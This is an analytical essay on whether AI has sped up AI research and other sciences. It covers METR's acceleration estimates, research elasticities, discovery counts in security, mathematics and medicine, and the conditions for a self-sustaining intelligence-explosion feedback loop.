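Industry-wide measures can also mislead by speeding up when no single company does. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth did. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows 10-fold,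 their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third. An index that tracks the best model from any company can steepen for the same reason when a faster-improving company takes the lead. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it follows one company.

### Progress on benchmarks and progress on research tasks

AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those tasks but more slowly on the less clearly defined work that fills most of a researcher's week. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. It also sees evidence that the estimate may be too low, because growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public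 models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Data from inside AI companies offer a partial check. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how often its agents finish real research tasks without help. iXBT reported that they completed 46 percent of short ones. A common measure of such results is the task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict. He concludes that real work is messier than benchmarks and that the gap is widening.

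If Naam is right, a doubled slope on AECI overstates how much faster AI is improving at research. Research itself may still have sped up. OpenAI's success rate measures what agents can do alone, but the staff METR interviewed said most of the benefit comes from people working with AI.

An agent that succeeds only about half the time can still speed up a researcher's work moderately. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time and the researcher does the task by hand whenever it fails, the task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 4 = 2.66 hours, so the researcher does such tasks 1.5 times as fast. If the agent succeeded 80 percent of the time, the researcher would do them 3.1 times as fast. These gains apply only to tasks short enough to hand over, and checking may take much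 longer than half an hour when a wrong result looks right.

Naam's critique uses little evidence from Anthropic, which had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. The two companies' agents and tasks may differ, so a slow rise in one company's success rate is weak evidence against a doubling at the other.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows a more direct measurement of algorithmic progress. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on the same eight chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes a year later. Because the hardware and target are fixed, only better algorithms and code can reduce the time, so the contest avoids AECI's problem of separating research from bigger training runs. The multiplier is the rate at which the logarithm of the record time falls now, divided by the rate at which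 it fell before. If the record used to halve every six months and now halves every three, progress is twice as fast.

Entrants also publish their changes, so anyone can see who contributed what. An April 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* classified the contributions as human or agent and considered what such contests can show about acceleration in AI research. Anthropic's index doesn't separate human and AI contributions, so METR had to estimate AI's share from interviews and redacted records.

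The contest has other weaknesses. The number of entrants and the hours they put in vary from month to month, and nobody records them, so a faster-falling record may just mean that more people joined. The easiest savings also go first, so the record could fall at a steady or slowing rate even if AI is contributing a lot. A trick that saves ten seconds on a small model may also do nothing for a large one. A speed-up in the contest would show that agents can help with this kind of optimisation, but its size would not carry over to a company such as Anthropic.

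### The elasticity implied by a multiplier of 1.9

If researchers' output rose by a known factor and this made progress 1.9 times as fast, the elasticity is ln 1.9 divided by the natural log of that factor. The table shows the elasticity for three possible gains in output, with and without adjusting for METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Progress sped up by 0.9 of its old pace, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast.

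| Gain in researcher output | Elasticity if AI caused all of the acceleration | Elasticity if AI caused 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 12× | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 4× | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 2× | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Uncertainty about the slope also affects the elasticity. For a fourfold gain, METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives elasticities from 0.29 to 0.74, before any adjustment for AI's share.

The twelvefold gain comes from informal Slack polls in October 2026, in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their own productivity. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

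The twelvefold gain is also the wrong number to compare with 1.9, even if every answer was accurate. The slope covers a whole year, and staff had that model only at the end. Work they did with its help in October can hardly have affected models that finished training in July. They had reported a gain about half as large with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and gains of about 2, 2.5 and 4 in the polls before that. The geometric mean of the five figures is 4.3. This average is crude, since the polls asked different people different questions, but it suggests that the row for a fourfold gain fits the year much better than the row for 12.

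The true gain may still have been smaller, for the reasons that make self-reports unreliable. If a reported fourfold gain was really twofold, the elasticity would double to 0.78. That would be surprisingly high, because labour cannot be the only input to AI research, and part of the index's rise comes from larger training runs that faster researchers do not affect.

The elasticity is a little higher when progress is compared with earlier years, because researchers already had some AI help then. If that help made them 1.3 times as productive, the median answer for March 2025 in METR's survey, a fourfold gain over working without AI is only a 3.1-fold gain over the earlier period, and the elasticity rises from 0.39 to 0.48. The elasticity measured over a year is also probably lower than the immediate one, because research gets harder as it advances, and by the end of the year Anthropic was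 working on problems it would otherwise have reached a year later.

To compare these numbers with estimates for algorithmic research alone, we have to remove the contribution of training compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumes that larger training runs account for a third of normal progress and that this part did not speed up. On those assumptions, algorithmic research must have become (1.72 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 2.08 times as fast for AI to raise overall progress to 1.72 times its old rate. With a fourfold gain, the elasticity of algorithmic research is 0.53, very close to the 0.55 in Redwood's formula. The agreement is partly luck, given how uncertain both the gain and the slope are.

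### Which conversions the evidence strains

The table shows how large the average gain over the year must have been for each published conversion to be right, using METR's central slope and the ends of its overall range. In each case, the calculation attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

| Conversion | Gain needed if progress rose 1.3× | If 1.9× | If 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 3.1× | 18× | about 160× |
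| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reports it | 1.9× | 5.1× | 18× |
| Greenblatt | 1.7× | 3.8× | 9× |
| Kwa, research and development only | 1.5× | 2.7× | 6× |

Anthropic's conversion fits the measured progress worst. It implied that progress would double only after a 40-fold gain, approximately, and it needs an average gain of 18-fold to explain the central estimate. Even the highest poll result, from the very end of the year, was only 12-fold. The conversion also fits poorly with the company's later statements. If progress was accelerating by a factor of 1.97 in the summer, while staff reported a gain of about sixfold, the elasticity was about 0.38, twice what Anthropic's April figures imply. Some of that acceleration had causes other than AI, but removing a fifth of it lowers the elasticity only to 0.32.

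Greenblatt's formula fits METR's central estimate if the average gain in staff speed was about fourfold, but his own estimate of the gain was much lower. He guessed in the spring that Anthropic's staff had become about 1.55 times as fast, which his formula converts into a speed-up of 1.18 in progress, and thezvi reports that he expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. His guess may have been right at the time, because AI tools improved a great deal in the months after Redwood Research published it. But an average gain of 1.55 over the whole year would fit METR's central estimate only if labour mattered far more than he assumes.

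Thomas Kwa's central estimate of the gain from coding agents, about 2.5, is close to the 2.7 his conversion requires. But his conversion leaves out larger training runs, which also raise AECI. With Greenblatt's allowance for them, a gain of 2.5 speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.44, which is below METR's central estimate but well inside its range.

Any of these conversions could still be right. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4, of which AI would account for 1.32. With that 1.32, a fourfold gain implies an elasticity of 0.20, almost exactly what Anthropic's April statement implied.

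## Checking whether other sciences have sped up

Scientists outside AI companies also produce more with AI's help, but it is harder to tell whether their fields are discovering things faster. Most sciences have no equivalent of a capabilities index to plot against time, and paper counts have long been a poor guide to progress.

### More papers without faster progress

The number of scientific papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress was constant or even slowing by any available measure, according to *Could AI slow science?* by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call this the production-progress paradox. They cite a survey in which scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the older ones about as important as the newer ones. They also cite Matt Clancy's finding that 90 percent of the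 discoveries behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50 percent for the 2015 prizes.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growing number of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so much, so when more papers appear they fall back on the well-known ones and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing many papers, which favours safe projects. If this is right, AI that makes papers easier to write will make the problem worse.

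They also worry that AI adds errors, and they found that machine learning had already led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Another worry is that AI may keep scientists using a wrong theory by making it predict well. Astronomers once kept the Earth-centred model of the planets accurate by adding epicycles, small extra circles in each orbit, and better predictions alone would never have led them to discover that the Earth goes round the Sun.

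The historical record is weaker evidence for this argument than it looks. The idea production function predicts steady progress despite growing effort whenever β is above zero, even if every extra paper helps a little. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that new fields keep opening up, so growing difficulty can explain at most part of the slowdown. But the trends they cite cannot show how much of the slowdown comes from difficulty and how much from crowding. The measures also have flaws, as they acknowledge. One measure, based on citations, does not class AlphaFold as a disruptive advance, although this program for predicting the shapes of proteins led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. The Nobel committees may also be taking longer to recognise good work.

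A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about the language models of July 2025, while people who predict rapid progress have far more capable systems in mind. This objection has become stronger since then, because an AI that settles a famous open problem is doing more than making papers easier to produce.

### What scientists gain from using AI

The largest study of individual scientists, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on articles from AI journals and conferences, then had it classify every title and abstract. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts. It identified 310,957 papers,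 or 0.75 percent, as using AI. Most used older methods such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, because language models arrived only at the end of the period.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

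These gaps would exist even if AI helped no one. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that used AI, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. Suppose each paper has a 0.75 percent chance of using AI, whoever writes it. A scientist with 100 papers then has a 53 percent chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 4 percent for a scientist with five papers. People in large, well-funded laboratories may also take up new methods sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of this bias, but they say they cannot fully establish cause.

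*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a better design for this purpose. It compares scientists who adopted language models with similar scientists who did not, before and after the adoption, so lasting differences in talent or funding largely cancel out. Adopters produced 23.7 to 89.3 percent more papers, depending on their field and background, according to the preprint. That is a factor of 1.2 to 1.9, well below three, though the two studies also cover different kinds of AI. Some bias may remain, because a scientist with several results waiting to be written up has more reason to start using a language model.

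The extra papers may also be worth less. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among manuscripts written with language models it is now a sign of a worse one. Many of these manuscripts have little substance behind their elaborate style. An uplift measured in papers therefore needs the same correction as one measured in lines of code.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

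If AI draws researchers towards the same problems, duplication rises and λ falls. Hao and colleagues tested whether it does by mapping papers as points, with papers on similar topics close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that did not, and measured how far each group spread from its centre. The AI papers spread 4.63 percent less and clustered in areas where data were plentiful. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that more people were working on similar problems without building on each other's results.

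The 4.63 percent is a difference between two groups of papers, not the amount by which science as a whole has shrunk. So few papers use AI that even a much narrower range among them would hardly change the overall range.

Later evidence on language models points the other way. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and less-cited papers. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been falling since at least 2015, and the fall slowed slightly after 2021. In biology and medicine it seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data sharing and authors' roles,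 they found that most of the drop came from journals standardising their formats.

So there is little sign yet that language models have made duplication worse. But Bekkerman and colleagues measured how scientists write, and a field's rate of discovery could double or halve without changing the variety of its vocabulary.

### Counting discoveries

METR's August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* uses public counts of discoveries to look for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

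The clearest break from trend is in computer security. The table shows how many security flaws became public in four sets of software, with the 2026 figures converted to an annual rate. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual rate relative to 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9× | 46% |
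| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3× | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× | 1% |

Many of the new flaws are minor. The more serious categories also grew, but generally more slowly. The total number of reported flaws rose by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10 percent. Attacks can follow a discovery by months or years, so that gap may close.

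These are progress multipliers, and converting them into elasticities requires knowing how much the effort spent looking for flaws grew, which nobody has published. In April Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing such flaws, and other companies have similar programmes. For Microsoft's products, a 2.5-fold rise in discoveries implies an elasticity of 0.40 if effort rose tenfold, or 1.3 if it only doubled.

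METR found that mathematics has probably sped up, but the acceleration is hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. To count results instead of papers, METR used lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up beforehand. On a list of 100 problems by Ben Green, 13 were solved between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more were solved, at least in part, in the eight months or so after Green revised the list in December 2025, two of them by AI. That is more than twice the old rate, but even at the old rate, there would be a more than 10 percent chance of three or more solutions in such a period.

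The lists of famous problems are even shorter. AI helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that Stephen Smale listed in 1998. Six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were open when METR compiled its data, and an AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. The much longer list of Erdős problems shows more solutions in 2026, many of them by AI, but it also shows an unexplained rise in 2024. METR also had to guess many of the dates.

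Seven data series on algorithms showed no clear break in trend by August. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, became 13.1 percent faster in 2024 and 0.6 percent faster in 2025, though its 2026 release was still to come. AI set the newest acknowledged record in a contest to train an image classifier. It cut the time by about 23 percent, which is not unusually large for that contest. The lack of a clear break puzzled METR because in January researchers had used a simple AI system to improve the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

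One of the seven series changed abruptly in the autumn. It tracks the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best proved value by 0.0024, to about 2.3713. OpenAI's AI then lowered it to 2.25, a drop 50 times as large, and proved that the exponent cannot be any lower. A series like this can look flat until the month it jumps, so the lack of a break in August was weak evidence about what AI could do.

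METR offers several reasons why fields might differ. People may have spent far more on AI in security than elsewhere, AI may suit some problems better than others, companies may keep their best algorithms secret, and the data may be too poor to show a real acceleration.

### Mathematics and the limits of human understanding

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can verify a formal proof without a laboratory, a patient or a training run, so an AI system can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guessed that perhaps 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics is deep thinking and routine mathematical labour, and that AI could plausibly make the field ten times as fast.

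Results from 2026 fit this view. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, according to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős problems, called a later set of OpenAI's proofs "big news". But he rejected talk of AI replacing mathematicians, because the system had drawn on more than a century of their theory.

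Once proofs become easy to produce, people who understand them are in short supply. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, even though the organisers limited each author to five. The programme committee has 99 members, so if each paper needs three readers, each member has about 50 papers to read or delegate.

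In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee says AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. It says such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. Each submission must now come with a video in which an author explains the work.

AI may also relieve some of this pressure. STOC lets reviewers use language models, and in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, the computer scientist Feige (2026) expects AI to make reviewing faster and better. Checking that a proof is correct is easier to automate than deciding which of 1,665 correct papers deserve attention.

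Whether mathematics has sped up depends on what counts as progress. Narayanan and Kapoor retell a story by the mathematician William Thurston, who proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field. Plenty of good questions remained, but his proofs were hard to follow, and newcomers saw little credit left to earn. Thurston thought neighbouring fields advanced more slowly as a result. The elasticity of mathematical progress with respect to AI could be very high if the aim is to know which statements are true, but much lower if the aim is for people to understand why.

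### Medicine and the wait for trials

AI can propose new drugs and materials far faster than anyone can test them. Benjamin Jones (2026), in the talk *AI in Research & Development*, gives the example of GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew. He treats such suggestions as the start of a research project. He argues that AlphaFold's protein shapes greatly help in designing drugs but will not make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast, because so many experimental steps remain.

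Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little time faster design can save. Moderna fixed the vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, a trial with about 30,000 people began on 27 July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. If the design had taken no time at all, the 342 days between the sequence's publication and authorisation would have been two days shorter, or 0.6 percent. The design relied on years of earlier research, which AI might have shortened. But most drugs also spend years in trials. These trials were unusually quick because governments paid for stages to overlap and the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months.

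Doing desk work faster can also produce nothing useful. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19. None led to a tool doctors could use, because their methods were flawed.

Long trials delay new drugs but do not by themselves limit how many arrive each year. If AI finds ten times as many good candidates and companies can test them all, ten times as many drugs eventually arrive each year. The rate is limited when money, patients or hospitals for trials run short. Suppose companies can test only 100 candidates a year and 10 succeed. If AI supplies ten times as many candidates, and choosing the best of them raises the success rate from 10 to 15 percent, the number of new drugs rises from 10 to 15 a year, an elasticity of 0.18 with respect to candidates. As with experimental compute, most of the benefit comes from choosing better tests.

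### How the elasticity should differ by field

The simplest prediction uses the fixed-proportions formula, in which the work that AI does not touch limits the overall speedup. The table shows the results for three shares of AI-assisted work. The 90 percent share is Duraisamy's guess for pure mathematics. The other two are illustrative, and 10 percent represents a field that spends most of its effort on trials or experiments.

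| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Progress if that work is 2× as fast | Progress if it is 10× as fast | Elasticity over the tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 0.26 |
| 10% | 1.05× | 1.1× | 0.04 |

Even in mathematics, this formula allows at most the tenfold acceleration that Duraisamy considers plausible. The limit is higher if mathematicians can change how they work, but actual progress will fall short of it if reading and reviewing take up more of their time as proofs multiply.

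Testing these predictions requires measuring effort as well as results. In mathematics, this would take a long list of problems chosen before AI could solve them, a reliable date for each solution, and a record of how many people and how much computing power went into the attempts. Comparing branches that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late would help separate AI's effect from other trends. Jones proposes linking AI benchmarks to the tasks each field depends on, which would show, before the results arrive, where better AI ought to matter.

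Measuring a speedup in medicine requires data from each stage of drug development, because approvals come too late to be an early signal. If AI is helping, the number of candidates entering trials should rise first, followed by the share that pass each phase. If there were more candidates but the same number of trials, the bottleneck would only have moved. A higher success rate would be better evidence of progress, unless companies had switched to easier diseases.

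The fields with good data are also unlikely to be typical. METR points out that scientists can usually judge progress by a single number only where results are easy to check, and those are the fields where AI should help most. Averaging the available data series would therefore probably overstate how much science as a whole has sped up.

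## Judging whether faster AI research would keep accelerating

A one-off rise in research effort speeds up progress only for a while. In AI research, however, better AI raises research effort, which in turn produces better AI. Further improvements also become harder to make, which slows progress. If the feedback outweighs this growing difficulty, progress keeps speeding up even when the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

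### The condition

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent while people and chips stay the same. Four things follow:

- Models trained with the same computing power become more capable. Capability rises by c percent.
- For each percent of extra capability, research effort rises by e percent, so effort rises by e × c percent.
- The extra effort makes efficiency grow λ × e × c percent faster.
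- Because efficiency is already 1 percent higher, further progress is harder, which makes efficiency grow β percent more slowly.

Growth speeds up if λ × e × c is larger than β. Dividing by β, and writing r for λ/β, gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive:

r × e × c > 1

In words, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. This product can be called the loop strength. Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale doesn't change the product, since a scale that doubles one of the two responses halves the other.

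If efficiency in a field is tripling every year and β is 1, a loop strength of 1.2 means the first doubling takes about seven months. Each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so the eleventh takes less than two months. If the loop strength is 0.8 and no people or chips are added, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

A loop strength below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. If it is 0.5, every 1 percent gain from outside the loop leads to a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. As long as people and chips keep growing at their usual rates, AI capability growth eventually settles at twice the rate it would have without the feedback. In general, the feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − loop strength).

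### Measuring the three factors

The returns to research, r, are again the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In AI, effort includes staff, experimental compute and the chips that run AI agents, and these grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates, weighting each input by its share of research spending.

Budget shares can serve as weights for combining inputs into one measure of research effort, because a company trying to get the most research for its money will keep buying each input until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. If chips take 70 percent of the budget and staff 30 percent, then 1 percent more chips costs 0.7 percent of the budget and must add 0.7/0.3 times as much research as 1 percent more staff. If staff then double while chips quadruple, effort doubles 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 times,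 a 3.2-fold rise. If the company buys badly, the shares reflect only what it believes each input is worth. An analyst who knows total research spending can instead estimate the growth in effort by subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in spending.

AI companies do not publish how much of their research budget pays for running agents, but the share has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

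The response of effort to capability, e, is the hardest factor to measure. A company could measure it by giving randomly chosen researchers a better model than their colleagues have and comparing what the two groups achieve. Without such an experiment, Cunningham and colleagues suggest taking the percentage increase in copies of a model that is equivalent to a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and multiplying it by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older estimates imply that a one-point gain is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more copies. If running AI takes a tenth of the research budget, one point then raises effort by 1.5 to 3 percent.

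The estimate of c, the response of capability to efficiency, assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. Existing models' scores rise by about 4.5 index points per doubling of training compute, which corresponds to a c of 6.5 in the units of the condition.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. With c at 6.5, e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more index point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

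To estimate the actual figure, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had meanwhile reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

e = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent per point. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

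The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Staff surveys tend to overstate gains, and the fourfold gain applies to people, while research effort also includes chips. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.55 on labour, the figure falls to 4.8 percent per point. If we replace the fourfold gain with the median gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers, the figure is only 2 to 4 percent, even without the labour weight.

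However, whether progress accelerates now depends on the response to the latest point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the response rose in a straight line from zero and averaged 9 percent, it ended the period at about 17 percent, already above the threshold.

Later polls do not clearly show a rise as steep as 15 percent per point. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 in March 2026, and users of its best internal model reported 12 in October. With training compute growing 4- to 5-fold a year, the calibration implies that the index should rise by about 17 points a year, or 10 in those seven months. A threefold rise in the reported gain over 10 points is 11 percent per point, or 5.5 percent if models were improving twice as fast. Both figures are below 15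 percent, but this is weak evidence because different people answered the two polls.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the speed of algorithmic progress.

### Which inputs move the result

The table changes one input at a time. The efficiency growth rates are all published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and the results are new calculations.

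| Change to the calibration | Gain per point needed | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10× a year | 7% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5× a year | 18% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5× a year | 42% | 0.21 |
| Research effort grows 2× a year | 10% | 0.89 |
| Research effort grows 5× a year | 22% | 0.38 |
| Staff gain of 2 instead of 4 | 15% | 0.28 |

The result depends most on the growth rate of efficiency, the only input whose published estimates vary enough to move the result past 1. The tenfold estimate covers every kind of software improvement, while the two lowest cover only the first stage of training, at large and small scale.

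The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. With c at 6.5 and the usual growth in training compute, it would imply a gain of about 25 index points a year, yet Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16. Either efficiency grew more slowly than that, or a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the index by less than a tenfold gain in training compute does. Either way, the loop strength is below 1.18.

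The growth rate of effort also changes over time, so an estimate of r has to use growth rates of efficiency and effort from the same years. The threefold rate comes from the years before agents did much research. If companies now run vastly more agents, effort is growing faster, and dividing an old growth rate of efficiency by a new growth rate of effort would make r look too low.

### What a doubled pace adds

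The calibration predates METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. By METR's central figures, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

This speed-up does not require a self-sustaining loop. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing at their old rates, a constant loop strength of 0.42 eventually produces it. After the same allowance for other causes, the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, correspond to loop strengths of 0.19 and 0.62. All three strengths are below 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, and the calibration's 0.56 falls within their range.

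But these figures assume that the pace has already settled. A much stronger loop would also pass through 1.7 on its way up, so a single year's speed-up cannot show whether the pace has settled there or is still rising. Burtsev (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. Large budgets can produce fast progress without any amplification, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

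How Anthropic's pace changes from here will be more informative. With a loop strength of 0.42, the pace should level off near its present value unless the number of people or chips starts growing faster. With a strength of 0.56, it should level off at 2.3 times the old pace. If the pace keeps climbing beyond 2.3 times while inputs grow as before, the loop must be stronger than the calibration suggests, and its strength may have passed 1.

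METR's result also provides a way to check e without relying on staff surveys. It implies that AI has made algorithmic research about 2.1 times as fast, after excluding progress from larger training runs. If extra effort acts like faster work, effort rose by the same factor, or 4.6 percent per point over 16 points. If it acts like extra staff, and λ is 0.5, effort rose 4.3-fold, or 9 percent per point. The calibration's 9 percent therefore looks less exaggerated than it did in September, though it is still at the upper end.

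### If AI does all the research

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson instead asked what happens once AI can do all AI research. If the software needs 1 percent less computing power, 1 percent more copies can run on the same chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so e × c is 1 and the condition simplifies to r > 1.

One study compared software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of researchers, and found that progress had probably been faster. Its range for r is 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

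Much of the gap between these numbers and 0.56 comes from different assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues count chips as well as people, which is partly why their r of 1 is at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. But someone who accepts that value could still expect a fully automated laboratory to reach the threshold. If all research spending went on running AI, and one index point were worth 15 to 30 percent more copies, the loop strength would be between 0.98 and 1.95. This range is an upper limit because it assumes no money is spent on experiments.

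Models that count copies of AI researchers can underestimate or overestimate acceleration. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that these models describe growth in the quantity of labour, not in intelligence. He considers them something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the models equate any great researcher with some number of first-year students.

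Tadepalli therefore splits the condition in two. The cost of running AI must fall fast enough, and AI must also take over human tasks fast enough. If only the cost falls, the tasks people still have to do limit progress. If AI takes over more tasks but costs the same to run, the company has to spread a fixed number of copies across more tasks.

Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by that of staff, about 2.4-fold, and gets returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. He measures the range of tasks by the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This gives returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

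Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. That figure depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence, so he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80 percent of simulations, which is a more robust result. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

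The efficiency result also depends heavily on how one counts effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, not experimental compute. If effort tripled every year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, his estimate of returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.84, and the condition would no longer hold.

### Loops through revenue and chips

All of this holds the number of chips fixed, but AI companies buy more chips when better models bring in more money. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them.

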